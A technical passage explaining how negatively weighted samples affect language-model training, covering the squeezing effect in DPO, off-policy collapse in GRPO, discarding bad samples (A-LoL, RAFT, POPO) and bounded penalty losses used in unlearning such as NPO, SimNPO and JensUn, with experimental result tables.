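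The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. The log-probability of the most likely next token, summed over every position in the preferred response, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). Ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the preferred responses, its direct target, by less, from −130 to −90.

Squeezing strengthens the tendencies a model had before training, even when its most likely tokens do not make a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why some models start to repeat phrases after preference training. When they fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses for more epochs before DPO, the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster afterwards. Fine-tuning had made the model's predictions more concentrated and the rejected responses less likely, and these are the two conditions under which a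 penalty most lowers the probabilities of the alternatives.

As a remedy, they also tried fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This raises the probability of the rejected responses, so DPO no longer penalises responses that are already very unlikely. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly, as predicted. They had two other language models judge the outputs of the resulting 1.8-billion-parameter model against those of a model prepared in the usual way.

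| Epochs of DPO | Share of comparisons won, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Share won, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO because it had just learned to imitate rejected responses. It was better after DPO, though the judges disagreed on how much. The extra fine-tuning also exposed the model to twice as many responses, so reduced squeezing may not explain the whole improvement.

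Later work finds the same cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. DPO shrinks its weights on pairs that contain them, but often not enough to keep the rejected response from dominating the update. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that negative updates make the error between the model's predictions and the training target grow fastest in the directions where the loss has the highest curvature. It proposes an optimiser that penalises high curvature.

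The proofs of squeezing consider only the negative update. DPO also has a positive update that pushes up the probability of the preferred response, and this can cancel part of the effect when the two responses share the same preceding text. The measurements include both updates and still show the probability moving as predicted.

### Responses that move together

Squeezing follows from the softmax alone. Shared parameters give a step on one response a second way of affecting the others.

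Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training example on another as a product of three factors. The first measures how far the model's prediction is from the training target, the second converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, and the third measures how similarly the network processes the two examples. They illustrate similarity with handwritten digits. Training a network to recognise a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to 4 when shown a 9, because the shapes are alike.

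In their DPO runs, rephrasings of the rejected responses also lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, even though neither appeared in the training data. This spillover is useful when the similar responses are also bad. In mathematics, however, a wrong solution may share most of its steps with a correct one, and a penalty on the whole solution lowers the probability of the shared steps too.

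*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds this side effect in GRPO and calls it "lazy likelihood displacement". The term covers any correct response whose log-likelihood falls during training or rises by less than a small chosen amount. Ordinary likelihood displacement, in which the probability of preferred responses falls, is more serious. In safety training, it can make a model refuse less often.

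*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies models that call a search engine while answering. It proves that the side effect is stronger when the wrong responses have a low probability under the current model, which also drives squeezing, and when the network's internal representations of them are similar to those of the correct responses. Penalising a wrong response is therefore most dangerous when it is both improbable and nearly right.

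### Stale answers and unlikely beginnings

The squeezing effect suggests that older data causes more trouble, because training has had time to make the wrong answers in it unlikely. *BAPO* (2025) tested GRPO with data of different ages and found that with older data, training was less stable and entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over its choices, fell faster.

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) traced the instability to particular tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on answers from a copy of the model that they refreshed only every 1,024 updates, rather than the usual four or so. GRPO's clipping excludes tokens whose importance ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. Under the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, it excluded more and more of the data and accuracy levelled off early, whereas with limits of 0 and 5 the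 model learned quickly and then collapsed.

Before each collapse, the average importance ratio of tokens in below-average answers dropped sharply, meaning the model had become much less likely to produce those tokens. In stable runs, the ratio stayed close to 1.

To find out which updates caused the collapse, Tian and colleagues marked every token in a below-average answer whose probability had fallen to less than one ten-thousandth of its original value. The collapse still happened when they left these tokens out of the updates, but not when they left out the other tokens that came after them.

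This happens because GRPO corrects each token separately. A token that has become 10,000 times less likely has a ratio of 0.0001, so it contributes very little to the update. The tokens after it may have ratios near 1, so GRPO penalises them at almost full strength, even though the model would now hardly ever write the text that leads to them. Training therefore keeps changing the model's predictions in contexts it hardly ever reaches, and because the parameters are shared, this also changes its predictions in contexts it does reach.

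GRPO's loss has a lower bound, so this collapse can happen without the loss diverging, as can the decline of preferred responses under DPO. Tian and colleagues prevented the collapse by skipping a below-average answer once any of its tokens had become that unlikely. Using this rule and only a few rounds of sampling, they matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five base models and trained about 1.5 times as fast.

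### Displacement, drift and instability

Huo and colleagues analyse what happens when a trainer reuses the same bad samples many times, assuming that the data and the weights stay fixed. Their results hold for language models and for Gaussian policies, which produce a number near some average and are trained by moving that average.

The outcome depends on ρ, the total size of the negative weights divided by the total of the positive weights. A ratio below 1 means that the total weight b is positive, so the three regimes have the same boundaries as in the theorem of Arnal and colleagues. For ρ below 1, attraction and repulsion balance at

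m⁺ + ρ/(1 − ρ) · (m⁺ − m⁻)

where m⁺ is the weighted average of the good samples and m⁻ that of the bad ones. The bad samples push the policy past the average of the good samples, to a point further away from themselves.

In the earlier squared-error example, the good target was 0 with weight +2, and the bad target was 1. With a weight of −1 on the bad target, ρ is 0.5 and the balance point is −1. With a weight of −1.8, ρ is 0.9 and the balance point is −9. At a weight of −2 there is no balance point, and the prediction drifts away at a constant speed. If the weight is more negative than −2, there is again a single balance point, but it is unstable, so any deviation from it, in either direction, grows without bound.

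For the three answers with V = 0.5, the formula gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.5 and −0.33. A language model cannot assign a negative probability, so it never reaches these values and its logits keep moving forever. Its probabilities still settle at 2/3, 1/3 and 0, as Arnal and colleagues prove. When Huo and colleagues say there is "no finite equilibrium", they are referring to the logits, so the policy's behaviour can still stop changing.

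Some displacement can be useful. Huo and colleagues built a simulated task in which the best action lay beyond the average of the good samples, on the side away from the bad ones. As they increased ρ from zero, the reward on new cases rose above what good samples alone could achieve, then fell as the policy overshot. At the highest values of ρ, some runs collapsed. Because they had placed the best action where repulsion would lead, the experiment shows that negative samples can help in this way, but not how often real tasks are arranged like this.

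They used the same Gaussian environment to test which bad samples cause the collapse, with 20 runs for each variant. Removing the bad samples close to the current policy made little difference. Removing or capping the influence of the distant ones eliminated the collapses and restored most of the reward. Reducing all negative weights equally also worked, so the overall strength of the repulsion matters too. But when they transferred the influence of the distant samples to the nearby ones, keeping the total the same, performance only partly recovered.

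Gaussian policies overstate the danger that distant samples pose to a language model, because the gradient on the model's logits does not grow with distance. But a response that training penalises at full strength on every pass still loses probability exponentially, and the penalty keeps changing the rest of the model long after the response has become too unlikely to matter.

The remedy that Huo and colleagues propose leaves positive weights alone and reduces negative ones once a response has become unlikely enough. Below a threshold probability π₀, they multiply the negative weight by

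(π(y)/π₀)^β

where β sets how quickly the penalty fades. With β = 1 and a threshold of 0.01, a wrong response with probability 0.0001 receives 1% of its original penalty. Its probability still falls, but in proportion to t^(−1/β) after t steps instead of exponentially. For whole answers from a language model, they apply the threshold to the average log-probability per token, so that long answers do not count as unlikely merely because they are long.

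Shrinking all the negative weights by a constant factor is less reliable than the fading penalty. For a Gaussian policy, it restores stability only if the factor brings ρ below 1, so the right factor depends on the data. The fading penalty needs no such adjustment to keep a Gaussian policy from diverging, because the repulsion from the bad samples vanishes at a distance while the attraction of the good samples remains.

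Huo and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, an arithmetic game, with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. Every method used the same fixed set of correct and incorrect answers for training. The main measure was pass@8, the share of puzzles for which at least one of eight sampled answers was correct.

| Method | Pass@8 | Correct when always choosing the likeliest token | Valid arithmetic expressions |
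|---|---|---|---|
| Fading penalty | 15.7% | 7.6% | 99.4% |
| Lowered baseline, after Arnal and colleagues | 14.4% | 6.8% | 99.5% |
| Variant of the method of Le Roux and colleagues | 14.4% | 7.5% | 99.1% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 2.3% | 66.2% |

DPO did far worse than the rest, even though its starting model had already been fine-tuned somewhat on the task. A third of its answers were no longer valid expressions, so the model had lost some of the basic format as well as its ability to find solutions. This fits the squeezing effect, since DPO kept penalising the same wrong answers, but the experiment did not track where the probability went.

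The other methods differ little. In a separate comparison with two runs per setting, training on the correct answers alone reached 14.0%, while the fading penalty reached 15.7%. Once distant bad samples no longer harmed training, using the wrong answers in this collection added at most a couple of percentage points.

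## Discarding the samples with negative weight

The simplest way to restore the lower bound is to set every negative weight to zero. Each response then contributes −max(w, 0) · log π(y) to the loss. No such term can be negative, so the loss cannot fall below zero.

In the example of eight answers, with the group mean as baseline, the two correct answers keep their weight of +0.75 and the six wrong ones drop out. Training then becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, except that a correct answer gets more weight on a question the model usually fails. The total weight rises from 0 to +1.5, which moves training away from the boundary where the policy collapses onto one response.

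The remaining loss is also easier to minimise. Aouali and Sakhi prove that a log-likelihood with positive weights is concave for policies whose logits are linear in their parameters, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. Objectives that estimate the expected reward through importance ratios can have a number of local maxima that grows exponentially with the number of actions. The guarantee does not extend to language models, because their logits are not linear in their parameters.

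### Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL

In 2023, Baheti and colleagues built a full training method around discarding. Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL) uses only data that already exist:

1. Fine-tune a model on the training data in the ordinary way and keep a frozen copy as the reference model.
2. Attach a small network to the frozen copy's last-layer features and train it to predict the reward that the reference model can expect on a prompt. Its training targets are the rewards of the reference model's own responses to a set of validation prompts.
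3. Use these predictions to compute the advantage of every training response.
4. Drop every response with a negative advantage.
5. Sample from the rest with probability proportional to the advantage.
6. For each sampled response, take a gradient step along the advantage times the clipped importance ratio times ∇log π(y).

The advantage determines both how often a response appears and how much weight it gets. For responses with equal ratios, the average effect is therefore proportional to the square of the advantage, so a response with twice the advantage of another has four times the effect.

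The importance ratio compares the probability of a response under the current model with its probability under the reference model. The reference model is treated as the source of the data because it was trained to imitate the data, although it did not write them. In the main experiment, the ratio was clipped to between 0.1 and 1.9. The ratio for a whole response fell outside these limits 89% of the time, so the clipped value usually showed little more than whether the response had become more or less likely. In a variant with a separate ratio for each token, only 24% of tokens fell outside the limits. Without clipping, the loss soon became numerically undefined.

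To test whether the method could learn from poor data, Baheti and colleagues trained chatbots on 88,000 upvoted and 87,000 downvoted replies from Reddit. The reward was the sum of five scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as fluency, safety and engagement. A-LoL discarded about 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. The per-token variant reached an average reward of 3.28 on the upvoted data and 3.18 on the downvoted data, while further ordinary fine-tuning on the upvoted replies reached 2.95. The method trained on these same scores, so the results do not establish that people would prefer its replies.

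### Results on the assistant task

The main experiment used the Helpful and Harmless Assistant dataset, which contains conversations with one preferred and one rejected final response. A-LoL used only the preferred responses and discarded about a third of them. The samples with negative weight in this experiment are therefore preferred responses that scored below expectation.

Baheti and colleagues compared A-LoL with DPO, which used both responses of each pair, and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that generates new responses throughout training. All runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. A separate reward model scored the trained models' responses, and human annotators compared some of them with the dataset's preferred responses.

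| Method | Average reward | Judged safer than the preferred response | Judged more helpful than the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.9 | not rated | not rated |
| PPO | 48.0 | not rated | not rated |
| DPO | 58.6 | 53.5% | 47.8% |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 46.7% | 53.5% |
| A-LoL with per-token ratios | 57.6 | 63.3% | 49.3% |

DPO had the highest average reward, but its responses were more than 1.5 times as long as A-LoL's. PPO mostly learned to give short, safe answers. Human ratings slightly favour A-LoL, but they cover fewer than 50 comparisons per method for safety and fewer than 140 for helpfulness. The best A-LoL variant leads DPO by 10 percentage points on safety and 6 on helpfulness, and each lead is about as large as its standard error.

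Discarding itself seems to have helped. A-LoL scored 57.3, while a version that used raw rewards as weights and kept every preferred response scored 55.1, although the two also weight the responses they share differently. In a separate ablation, removing the responses with negative advantages worked better than training on them.

Many of the discarded responses were bad in absolute terms. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 preferred responses with the lowest advantages and found that 26 were unsafe and two more expressed inappropriate opinions. An annotator who must choose between two bad responses has to prefer one, and ordinary fine-tuning would then train the model to imitate it.

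### The indirect pressure on bad responses

A discarded response can still become less likely, because probabilities sum to 1 and any gain for good responses comes at the expense of the rest. Suppose the model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.4, a wrong answer B with probability 0.4 and another correct answer C with probability 0.2. The trainer has sampled A and B but not C. One step of size 1 on the logits has these results:

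| | A (correct, sampled) | B (wrong, sampled) | C (correct, not sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Reinforce A and discard B | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Reinforce A and penalise B | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Discarding B still cuts its probability by more than two fifths. C is correct, but its probability also falls by almost a third, because training on A alone provides no information that C is better than B. Penalising B as well as training on A lowers B's probability much further and leaves C's about the same as discarding B does.

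Xu and Fang (2026), in *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts*, derive this pressure for their method, Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO). For each question, POPO samples eight answers and trains only on the correct ones, with weights proportional to their current probabilities and scaled to sum to 1. For a wrong answer y′ with logit z(y′), the gradient of the loss is

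∂L/∂z(y′) = π(y′) · [1 + β · (log π(y′) + H)]

H is the policy's entropy, and β is the strength of the entropy bonus. The 1 in the brackets comes from imitation. Raising the logit of y′ lowers the log-likelihood of every correct answer at the rate π(y′), and because the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum of these log-likelihoods falls at the same rate. The weights do not change, since a higher logit for y′ shrinks all the correct probabilities by the same factor.

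The other term comes from the entropy bonus and is usually small. −H is the average log-likelihood of the policy's own answers, so at Xu and Fang's setting of β = 0.01 the bracket stays positive unless the log-likelihood of y′ is more than 100 below that average. Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit of nearly every wrong answer the model might give.

Without the entropy term, the push is π(y′), so it fades as the answer becomes unlikely, while the push from an explicit penalty stays strong. Discarding therefore avoids the prolonged pushing down of already unlikely answers that causes squeezing.

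Unfortunately, the same formula applies to correct answers that the trainer happened not to sample, because the theorem's proof uses only the fact that y′ is not among the sampled correct answers. The theorem also treats each response as a separate option with its own logit. In a real network with shared parameters, reinforcing a correct solution can raise the probability of a wrong solution that shares most of its steps, and once the samples with negative weight are discarded, no direct penalty counters this.

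Xu and Fang report that POPO beat GRPO on average across five mathematics benchmarks with all six models they tried, by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points in pass@8. Discarding wrong answers does not by itself explain the lead. POPO also gives more weight to likelier correct answers and keeps the model's internal representations close to those of a slowly updated copy. On the two benchmarks used for ablations, the full method averaged 37.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and GRPO averaged 33.3%. The ablated versions of POPO still discarded every wrong answer but scored below GRPO, with averages of 32.9% with equal weights, 31.7% without the constraint on representations and 30.9% without the slow updating.

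### Keeping or dropping compared with graded weights

Once a trainer has dropped the bad samples, it can weight the rest equally or give the better ones more weight. The choice matters less as the threshold for keeping a sample rises. Suppose the rewards of the responses to a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the trainer keeps the better half and weights it equally, the policy that minimises the loss has an expected reward of 0.75. Weighting the same half by advantage raises this to 0.83. If the trainer keeps only the best 1%, equal weights already give 0.995, and unequal weights can add at most 0.005.

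The molecule experiments by Wa and colleagues are consistent with this. Their method keeps a collection of the best molecules found so far, called elites, and fine-tunes the generator on it. The method also uses the generator in a genetic search, which proposes new molecules by modifying good existing ones. The table gives the change in average score relative to each generator's usual optimiser.

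| Training rule | SAFE-GPT | GenMol | InVirtuoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search without fine-tuning | +0.086 | 0.000 | +0.032 |
| Search, then fine-tuning on elites with equal weights | +0.119 | +0.016 | +0.076 |
| Search, then fine-tuning on elites with graded weights | +0.082 | +0.019 | +0.049 |
| Fine-tuning on elites from the generator's own samples, without search | −0.006 | −0.105 | −0.134 |

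Equal weights did better than graded ones on two generators and about as well on GenMol, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The graded weights were centred on the elites' average, so every elite below it got a weight of zero and the generator learned from fewer good molecules.

The last row shows a limit of selection. When the elites came only from the generator's own samples, fine-tuning concentrated the generator on molecules it could already produce and rarely led to better ones. The improvements came from the genetic search, and fine-tuning consolidated them.

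### Rejection sampling compared with GRPO

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies the keep-or-drop rule to a model's own answers. The model answers each question several times, the trainer fine-tunes it on the correct answers, and the improved model produces the next batch. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared a version called RAFT with methods that also use wrong answers. Its variant RAFT++ adds importance ratios and clipping so the trainer can safely take more than one step on each batch.

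They trained two models on mathematics problems with four answers per question and measured average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | Treatment of wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | discards all | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | discards all | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | penalises all | 53.9% | 24.2% |
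| GRPO | penalises those in mixed groups | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a percentage point of GRPO on both models and beat REINFORCE, which had access to all the wrong answers. Correcting for stale samples raised accuracy more than using the wrong answers did. Results on smaller models are less favourable to discarding them. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) found in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* that RAFT left a half-billion-parameter model well below its starting accuracy.

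RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed markedly after about 100 iterations and ended slightly behind. Its entropy fell much faster, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this drop, because a model that keeps giving similar answers finds few new solutions to learn from. They supported this explanation by raising RAFT++'s upper clipping limit on the Llama model from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability per batch. Entropy then stayed higher, and learning slowed less in the later stages.

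This does not contradict the theorem of Arnal and colleagues, in which a high baseline narrows the policy and a baseline of zero preserves a mixture of correct answers. The theorem assumes that every response appears in the data as often as μ produces it, but with four samples per question, most correct answers are missing from any one batch. Training on the batch lowers the probability of the missing answers, so the next batch is even less likely to include them. Penalties on fresh samples work against this because they mostly hit wrong answers that currently have high probability, and so spread probability over the alternatives.

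Discarding samples does not necessarily reduce variety when the data come from a more varied source. In the assistant experiment, a much larger model wrote the training responses, and A-LoL's outputs repeated fewer phrases than those of DPO or PPO. But that measure compares wording across prompts, so it does not show how many different answers the model can give to one prompt.

### Discarding only some of the negative samples

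Xiong and colleagues also looked for the wrong answers that did the most harm. Starting from REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1, they removed every question on which all four answers were wrong. This raised the training reward more than any other single change they tried, but removing questions with only correct answers helped little. The weights in an all-wrong group sum to −4, and when the sum is negative, the policy tends to collapse onto outputs that were already likely.

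Removing both kinds of group gives Reinforce-Rej, which still penalises wrong answers on questions with mixed results. It reached 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the Llama model, level with GRPO. They conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring questions that the model always fails. That explanation is incomplete. Subtracting the group mean also gives an all-wrong group zero weight, but it did not improve the reward in the same ablation.

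*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RED-DROP, a method that discards only the excess wrong answers. When a group has more wrong answers than correct ones, the trainer drops wrong answers at random until the numbers are equal, then recomputes the advantages. If two of eight answers are correct, it drops four of the six wrong ones. The mean reward is then 0.5, so each remaining correct answer has a weight of +0.5 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.5.

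RED-DROP does not restore the lower bound on the loss, because negative weights remain. It also does not change the balance between right and wrong answers to a question. Each wrong answer is kept with probability one third, so its average weight is −0.5/3, or about −0.17, compared with +0.5 for a right answer. This is the same three-to-one ratio as in the original weights of +0.75 and −0.25. On average, RED-DROP therefore changes only the size of a group's update, though the random choice also adds noise.

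In tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, RED-DROP did about as well as a REINFORCE variant with wide clipping limits, on both fresh and older samples. Yao and colleagues justify dropping samples by deriving the group-mean update without assuming that the samples come from the current model. Under this derivation, a trainer may choose which samples to compare, but they do not prove that the resulting updates improve the policy.

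### Costs and suitable uses

Discarding samples with negative weight can save time if the data already exist. On the assistant task, estimating advantages for A-LoL took about four hours, but filtering cut the number of training steps from 9,000 to 6,093, and the whole run finished sooner than ordinary fine-tuning. If the model must generate its own samples, discarding the wrong answers wastes the computation used to generate them.

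As with GRPO, a question with no correct sample contributes no gradient, so the model cannot learn from it until it solves it by chance or improves through training on other questions. Penalising all the failures would give these questions a gradient, but in experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the penalties did more harm than good.

Discarding also ties the model to the distribution of the data. If one correct method appears in the data ten times as often as another, a model that fits the data perfectly will use it ten times as often, even if the rarer method is more elegant or easier to check. Graded rewards can correct this only if the scorer gives the better method a higher score.

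These drawbacks are smallest for fixed collections of responses written by other models or people, where good examples are plentiful and no more can be generated. Negative weights are also most dangerous with such data, because training repeats the same bad responses on every pass. Discarding is a sensible default there, and also for short runs on a model's own answers when it already solves a fair share of the problems. It is a weaker choice for long runs on hard problems, where correct answers are scarce and the model has to keep finding new ones.

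## Penalty losses that stay bounded

Discarding bad samples restores the loss's lower bound but loses any information they carry. A trainer can instead keep them and replace the term log π(y), which has no lower bound, with a function that has a minimum or levels off.

If the penalty is a function f of the log-likelihood, its gradient is f′(log π(y)) · ∇log π(y). The model's parameters therefore move in the same direction as under the plain penalty, and only the strength of the push changes. The factor f′ is always 1 for the plain penalty and equals π(y) on average in on-policy training. For the penalties below, f′ lies between these two values or close to one of them.

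### Unlikelihood training

An early bounded penalty had nothing to do with rewards. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model continued a text by always choosing the likeliest token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For each unwanted token they added the term

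−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token. The term falls to zero as p approaches zero and can go no lower.

Its factor is p/(1 − p). A token with probability 0.5 gets the same push as under the plain penalty, a token with probability 0.01 gets about a hundredth of it, and a token with probability 0.000001 gets about a millionth. For unlikely tokens, the factor almost equals the on-policy factor. Above 0.5 it exceeds 1, so mistakes with high probability get a stronger push than under the plain penalty.

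The weaker push also reduces squeezing. In the earlier example of four options, a plain penalty on the option with probability 0.01 raised the top option's probability from 0.60 to 0.68. The same step with the unlikelihood term raised it only to 0.601.

The method works on tokens because whole responses are too improbable for it. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so −log(1 − p) would have practically no effect on it. The trainer must therefore decide which tokens to penalise, which is easy for repetition. Welleck and colleagues penalised tokens that had occurred earlier in the text and, in a second variant, tokens that belonged to a repeated sequence in the model's own continuation. The second variant reduced repetition substantially in fewer than 1,500 updates.

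A wrong solution to a mathematics problem doesn't come with such a list. Applying the term to every token in the solution would penalize the most predictable tokens most heavily, and these are often part of common words and routine steps that correct solutions also need.

### Negative preference optimization

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private details or copyrighted text, from a trained model. Many methods use gradient ascent, which raises the training loss on the data to forget. This is equivalent to giving each of those samples a weight of −1, and the weighted loss has no lower bound.

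Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replaced log π(y) with

(2/β) · log(1 + R^β)

where R is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model, here the model before unlearning. The loss approaches zero as R does. Its factor is

2R^β / (1 + R^β)

which is exactly 1 at the start, when R = 1. How fast it falls depends on β.

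| Ratio R | Factor for β = 0.1 | Factor for β = 0.5 | Factor for β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| one in a million | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

With β = 0.1, the push on a response is hardly weakened when the response has become a hundred times less likely, since 77% of the original push remains. It falls to 2% only when the probability ratio reaches 10⁻²⁰. Long responses can reach that ratio through much smaller changes per token. A 100-token response does so once each token has lost 37% of its probability.

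The loss starts at (2/β) · log 2 and can fall by at most that amount, which is 1.4 for β = 1 and 13.9 for β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, this amount grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to that of gradient ascent.

### Linear and logarithmic divergence

A bounded loss of this kind slows the fall of the log-likelihood without ending it. Let x = log R, and suppose that a full-strength step lowers x by 1. Gradient ascent then lowers x by 1 at every step. Under negative preference optimization the factor is about 2e^(βx) once R is small, and solving for x after t steps gives approximately

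x = −(1/β) · log(1 + 2βt)

After 1,000 steps, x is −1,000 under gradient ascent, about −53 with β = 0.1 and about −7.6 with β = 1. The ratio falls in proportion to t^(−1/β), the same rate as under the fading penalty of Huo and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier. They assume that the examples to forget are nearly orthogonal, so an update on one barely affects the others. They show that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but logarithmically under their loss. The theorem does not cover neural networks, where examples affect one another.

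Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They first trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on all the authors, then trained it to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Model utility combines nine measures of performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one trained without the data to be forgotten, and they count values above 0.05 as success.

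Gradient ascent soon drove model utility to zero, and the model produced gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply. The timing of the peak varied from case to case without a clear pattern, which makes it hard to know when to stop training. With the bounded loss, forget quality rose to a plateau and stayed there. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only variants of the bounded loss passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. At 10%, only the variant with an added imitation term on the data to keep passed the threshold and preserved much of the model's utility.

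### What later unlearning work found

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the 5% task in *Simplicity Prevails*. The "retain term" in their results is an ordinary likelihood term on the data to keep.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Trained without the data | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.00000001 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | below 0.00000001 | 0.56 |
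| Negative preference optimization with retain term | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO with retain term | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Most of the difference in utility between gradient ascent and the bounded losses comes from the retain term, which raises utility from 0.00 to 0.56 even when the penalty is unbounded. Bounding the penalty adds only another 0.01 to utility but raises forget quality from almost zero to 0.79.

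Fan and colleagues also found a weakness in using the reference model. Unlearning starts from that model, so R and the factor are both 1 at first for every response, however well the model has memorized it. The first updates are therefore gradient ascent, and utility drops most during them. Their variant, SimNPO, replaces R^β with π(y)^(β/n), where n is the number of tokens in the response, and so needs no reference model. It also divides the push by n, which gives short answers more weight. Models trained with negative preference optimization had forgotten short answers less well, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the data and 0.81 on the longer half.

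Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) report a much larger loss of utility in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. On the same 5% task, negative preference optimization reduced their model's utility from 0.76 to 0.11. They suspected that the loss also penalised ordinary words in the answers, so they restricted it to words that carry the unwanted information, but the model still lost 74% of its utility. They argue that this happens because a loss on probabilities does not specify which logits should change. The model can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising those of other tokens, and raising the others disturbs unrelated predictions. They therefore penalise the token's logit directly and add an imitation term for the ordinary words, which together preserved most of the utility.

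The bounded losses look even weaker under stricter tests. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question, with and without other questions and answers placed before it. They also had a language model compare the quality of ordinary responses before and after unlearning, with a win rate of 0.5 meaning no change. They ran two tests on different models, one using little-known historical facts and the other using knowledge about ten famous people.

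| Method | Historical facts still recoverable | Win rate | Facts about people still recoverable | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 0.50 | 79% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 2% | 0.22 | 22% | 0.42 |
| Negative preference optimization | 6% | 0.27 | 50% | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 0.10 | 43% | 0.47 |
| JensUn | 0% | 0.48 | 61 in 1,000 | 0.52 |

On the historical facts, negative preference optimization was hardly better than its unbounded counterpart, and SimNPO was worse on both measures. On the famous people, the bounded losses preserved response quality but left about half of the knowledge in place.

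Singh and colleagues propose JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea" instead of giving the original answer. It minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is bounded above and below. If the model gives a token of the new answer a probability q, the total size of the gradient on the logits is q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q). At q = 0.001 this is 0.007, compared with 2.0 for the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence. The small early gradients matter, because a variant with the Kullback–Leibler divergence forgot nearly all the historical facts but had a win rate of only 0.36. Controlling the early updates and where the probability goes therefore protects a model more than a lower bound on the loss does.

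### A quadratic penalty on the log-ratio

The penalties so far approach their minimum only as the bad response's probability approaches zero. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, analyse an objective whose optimum is finite. Let x be the logarithm of the importance ratio, so that x = 0 when the current policy equals the behaviour policy, and let A be the response's advantage. For each response, training maximises

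A·x − (λ/2)·x² = A²/(2λ) − (λ/2)·(x − A/λ)²

The right-hand side is largest at x = A/λ. As a loss, the negative of this expression never falls below −A²/(2λ).

In the example of eight answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. With λ = 0.1, the optimum is x = −2.5, which leaves the answer with 8% of its original probability. The push weakens steadily as x approaches the optimum and reverses beyond it, so training raises the answer's probability if it has fallen too far. The loss goes to plus infinity as the probability approaches zero. In practice, this protects the model only if λ is large enough. With λ = 0.001, the optimum is x = −250, and the answer's probability becomes negligible long before x reaches that value.

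These optima treat every response separately, but probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose the behaviour policy gives a correct answer with probability 0.25 and a wrong one with probability 0.75, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25, and λ is 0.5. The separate optima would multiply the correct answer's probability by e^1.5 = 4.5, which gives 1.12. Sakhi and colleagues show that the optimum instead satisfies

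log R + τR = A/λ

where R is the importance ratio and τ is a number, the same for all responses to the prompt, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here τ is about 0.26, and the two probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40.

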